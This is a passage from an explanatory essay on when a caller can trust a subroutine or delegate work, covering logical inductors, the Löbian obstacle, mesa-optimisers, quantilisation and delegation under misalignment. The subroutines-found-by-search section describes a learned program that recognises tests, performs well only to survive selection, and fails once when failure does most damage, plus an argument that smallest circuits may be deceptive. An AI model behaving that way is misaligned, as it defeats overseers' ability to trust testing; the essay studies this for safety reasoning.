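2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
3. Trading programs buy and sell shares at these prices. Each program must choose its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can increase its possible winnings without limit while keeping its possible losses limited.

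Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have. They designed logical inductors around only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation by traders, and the other ten follow from those two.

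A theorem in "Logical Induction" applies directly to subroutines. Let the nth statement be that a program's nth output is correct. Suppose the statements are easy to write down and all provable. The price of the nth statement on day n then tends to $1, even if each proof takes far longer than the last. If the price kept falling below $0.99, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least a cent. Repeating this forever would bring unlimited winnings, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

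Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor learning to trust a subroutine to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After Hardy had confirmed enough of them, he had reason to believe later ones he could not yet prove. A logical inductor can also learn a subroutine's failure rate. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, and the errors look random to every program with as much running time as the inductor, the inductor learns to give each new output about a 99% probability of being correct.

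A caller may also not know whether a call will ever return. If none of the programs in a sequence ever halts, the inductor learns to assign a probability near zero to the nth program halting within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. It can do this even when no proof exists that the programs run forever. The caller can use these probabilities to decide when to stop waiting, though they don't solve the halting problem.

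However, all these guarantees hold only in the limit. The error eventually stays within any given tolerance, but the theorem puts no bound on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable function gives the time that the price of each provable statement takes to approach 1. With such a function, a computer could wait that long and then use the price to determine whether a statement is provable, which no algorithm can do in general.

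A caller can therefore infer little about the next call from the guarantee. An inductor would still meet the definition if its prices for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary ones, because a trader can win only a limited amount in that time. Suppose a subroutine is right on every call except the millionth. The prices still tend to 1, and the inductor may assign the millionth output as high a price as the others. A caller who needs a failure probability for the next call has to estimate it from a finite sample and assume that the next input resembles those in the sample.

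The guarantee also relies on the theorem prover eventually settling the earlier cases. It covers outputs that the caller can't check yet, but helps little with outputs that no calculation will ever settle, such as a judgment about whether a refrigerator serves the buyer's long-term values. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tries out trading programs by brute force and cannot focus on the question its user cares about.

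### Trusting a more capable subroutine

A caller who could predict everything a subroutine would do wouldn't need to call it, so she has to trust it for some other reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for the problem of trusting a future self or a successor to pursue one's goals without being able to predict its exact actions. Its example is a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but doesn't plan each step. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* considers a reasoner that has to draw reliable conclusions about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

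A caller cannot usefully approve a subroutine in advance by proving it safe if both rely on the same axioms. Suppose each takes an action only if it can prove from those axioms that the action is safe. To approve the subroutine, the caller has to prove that whenever the axioms prove an action safe, it really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system of axioms that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. The caller can therefore prove what she needs about a given action only if she can already prove that the action is safe.

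She can therefore prove that the subroutine's reasoning about a particular action is sound only if her axioms already prove that action safe, in which case she could have found that proof herself. If her axioms proved the subroutine's reasoning sound for every statement, they would also prove every false statement. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this inability to form trust through proof the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

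The caller could avoid the obstacle by giving the subroutine weaker axioms that she can prove sound from her own. But the subroutine would then have to give still weaker axioms to any successor it created, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

A subroutine that returns its proofs avoids the problem, because the caller can check the proof that a particular action is safe and doesn't need a general principle about everything the subroutine might prove. The problem matters when the subroutine acts on its own or its proofs are too long for her to check.

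Trusting a successor without good reason causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, and any day will do. It can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which can do the same. If every version does this, nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. In this example, a deadline would prevent it, because the last version has nobody to leave the job to.

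Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

Logical inductors have a related property. If an inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 80%, it would give the statement a probability of at least about 80% now. It relies on its later conclusion without working through the reasoning behind it. But this is again guaranteed only in the limit, and it applies to the inductor's own beliefs rather than the actions of a separate subroutine.

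The results in *Understanding Trust* concern versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how it will react to every possible observation. Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out that this demands a lot of the earlier, less capable agent. With two actions and 60 possible observations, there are 2^60 ways to assign an action to every observation, so the agent has to search a space as large as the 60-link network's before it can hand over the work.

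### Subroutines found by search

Developers create most machine-learning systems by searching a large space of possible programs for one that scores well on tests, rather than by writing the program line by line. Such a search can confirm how a program behaves in the tested states, but not what goal, if any, the program has.

Suppose the manager finds her routing program this way, and in every test the shortest route uses the newest cables. A program that selects short routes and one that selects new cables would get the same score. They would first choose different routes when the newest cable is part of a long detour. If the manager checks the length of each route, she can reject the detour whichever program she has. The difference between the programs matters when her check is incomplete or comes too late.

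Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under subsystem alignment, the problem of making sure that an agent's parts don't work against its goals. They call the original search a base optimiser. If it finds a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, they call that program a mesa-optimiser. In their example, a base optimiser with the goal of getting pizza produces a mesa-optimiser with the goal of kneading dough. The mesa-optimiser's objective only has to be useful in the cases the base optimiser tests. It is also likely to be simpler than the base optimiser's, since a program that repeated the whole search would save no work.

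A mesa-optimiser could recognise the tests and do well on them only so that the search keeps it. Developers could try to make deployment look like another test, but Demski and Garrabrant expect this to give poor guarantees. Good average performance offers little assurance if the program can choose to fail once, when failure would do the most damage.

A program that should output 1 forever, where a single 0 is a catastrophe, illustrates the difficulty of verifying a black box from its outputs. Some faulty programs output 1 for a very long time before the first 0. To be certain that a program is correct from its outputs alone, a tester has to wait as long as any faulty program of the same length could take to output its first 0. This waiting time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. A similar quantity is the maximum number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine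 with a given number of states can run before halting. It is 107 for four states and 47,176,870 for five, and is unknown for six.

This argument concerns certainty about an unlimited series of outputs. A caller who needs only 10,000 outputs can ignore anything that would go wrong later. She can also reset the subroutine before each call so that it can't count its calls. A random sample is then informative again, if nothing in the inputs distinguishes tests from real use. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that developers can meet this condition for an agent acting in the world, because the future always differs from the training data in some way.

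Limiting the size of the program might exclude unwanted optimisers. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem is always free of them. One can argue informally that it is, because a circuit with a hidden aim has to use some of its gates to work out that it should behave well for now. A circuit that simply did the task could leave out those gates and so would be smaller.

The argument assumes that the task and the hidden aim use separate gates. But the smallest circuit for a varied task may work by searching for what to do in each case, and then the same gates would serve both the task and the hidden aim. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that for at least some tasks the smallest circuit would be deceptive. Even if the smallest circuits were not deceptive, that fact would be hard to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest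 circuit for a task, and ordinary training doesn't look for it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that short programs deserve only somewhat more trust than long ones. Each increase in length enormously increases the testing required, and limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem.

The caller's own check also becomes less reliable when the subroutine searches for outputs that pass it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the check catches 90% of bad ones. Roughly 100 bad candidates will pass for every good one, so if the subroutine generates candidates at random and returns the first that passes, about 99% of its outputs will be bad. The check is as accurate as in the cost example, but a caller who estimated p from work produced in some other way would expect far fewer failures.

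Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, a way to limit this kind of damage. The subroutine picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a distribution the caller trusts, instead of returning the candidate with the highest score. If scores in that distribution are wrong by e on average, the chosen candidate's score is too high by at most e/f on average. For example, if firms on an approved list misstate the value of their layouts by $50 on average, picking at random from the best-scoring 10% limits the average overestimate to $500, while picking from the best 1% raises the limit to $5,000. The caller still has to find a trustworthy distribution and estimate its average error.

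### Two accounts of when to delegate

So far, a failure has meant an output that the caller would reject if she understood it. A subroutine can also be competent but have different goals from the caller. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should delegate to such an agent. In its model, both maximise expected utility, and the principal is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and values.

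Herrmann and colleagues first consider universal delegation, where the principal is willing to hand any decision to the agent. If the two share values, this requires total trust, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. The agent must share every strict preference she has between two actions once she knows what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

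Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent is better informed but too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is coming and 40% when it isn't. At 50 cents, the agent buys only when it will rain, while the principal could only guess. At 90 cents neither would ever buy, and at 30 cents both always would. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

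The principal still disagrees with her agent. If she learned that it had said 60%, she would know that rain was certain and would pay 90 cents, which the agent would refuse to do. If she had the time, she would do better still by asking for its forecast and deciding herself.

Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, reach, meaning the actions available to the agent, which affect the problems it will encounter. Suppose a manager who negotiates with local suppliers saves $1,000 a year. An agent that can deal with suppliers everywhere might save $5,000 and spend $2,000 of that on its own aims, which still leaves her with $3,000. But if its wider contacts also bring a 1% chance of a dispute that costs $500,000, the average loss is $5,000, and she should keep negotiating herself. A principal may be right to turn down an agent that would handle any given problem better than she would, because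 it would face worse problems.

This approach lets the principal compare misalignment with competence on a single scale. However, she needs probabilities for the agent's beliefs, its values and the problems it will meet, and she largely doesn't know these things when the agent is a black box. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not behave like ideal maximisers of expected utility, and expect this to make delegation harder.

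Tomašev and colleagues focus more on what happens after the principal hands over the work. They set aside most tasks simple enough for an ordinary system subroutine, and consider networks of people and AI agents that pass work to one another. Their framework has no formula like the cost rule, but it covers many of the same quantities. Verifiability is how difficult and resource-intensive the result is to check, criticality is how much a failure would matter, and subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. They argue that highly verifiable work, such as a mathematical proof, allows "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research requires either an agent the principal has good reason to trust or resource-intensive supervision.

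They describe four options for an AI agent with a task to complete. It can do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use an outside agent that has earned its trust, or try a new one. Under the cost rule, the last three differ mainly in how well the caller knows p. They also warn about long delegation chains in which each agent accepts any request that breaks no explicit rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then pass through the whole chain, so they want agents to question ambiguous requests, even permitted ones.

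Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting work that is hard to verify as a whole until its parts can be verified. In the discussion with Wentworth, a commenter called DirectedEvolution had argued similarly that a non-expert can outsource any achievable task by dividing it into parts that are easy to verify and can each be rewarded. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but he could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them back. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody at the time had a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked.

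Wentworth broadly accepted this, but not the suggestion that a principal could also outsource the search for a way to verify. Someone who doesn't understand a subject well enough to judge the work may be no better at judging a proposed test of it. He recommends that people learn more about the subject so that they can verify more, and therefore delegate more.

After splitting a task, the principal also has to check that the parts together complete it. Suppose she divides a task into 20 parts and checks each so thoroughly that only one in 1,000 contains an undetected error. If errors are independent, all 20 parts are right 98% of the time. But if she has a 10% chance of dividing the task wrongly, for example by leaving out a necessary part, the finished work is right only about 88% of the time. Checking the 20 parts more carefully can't raise that above 90%.
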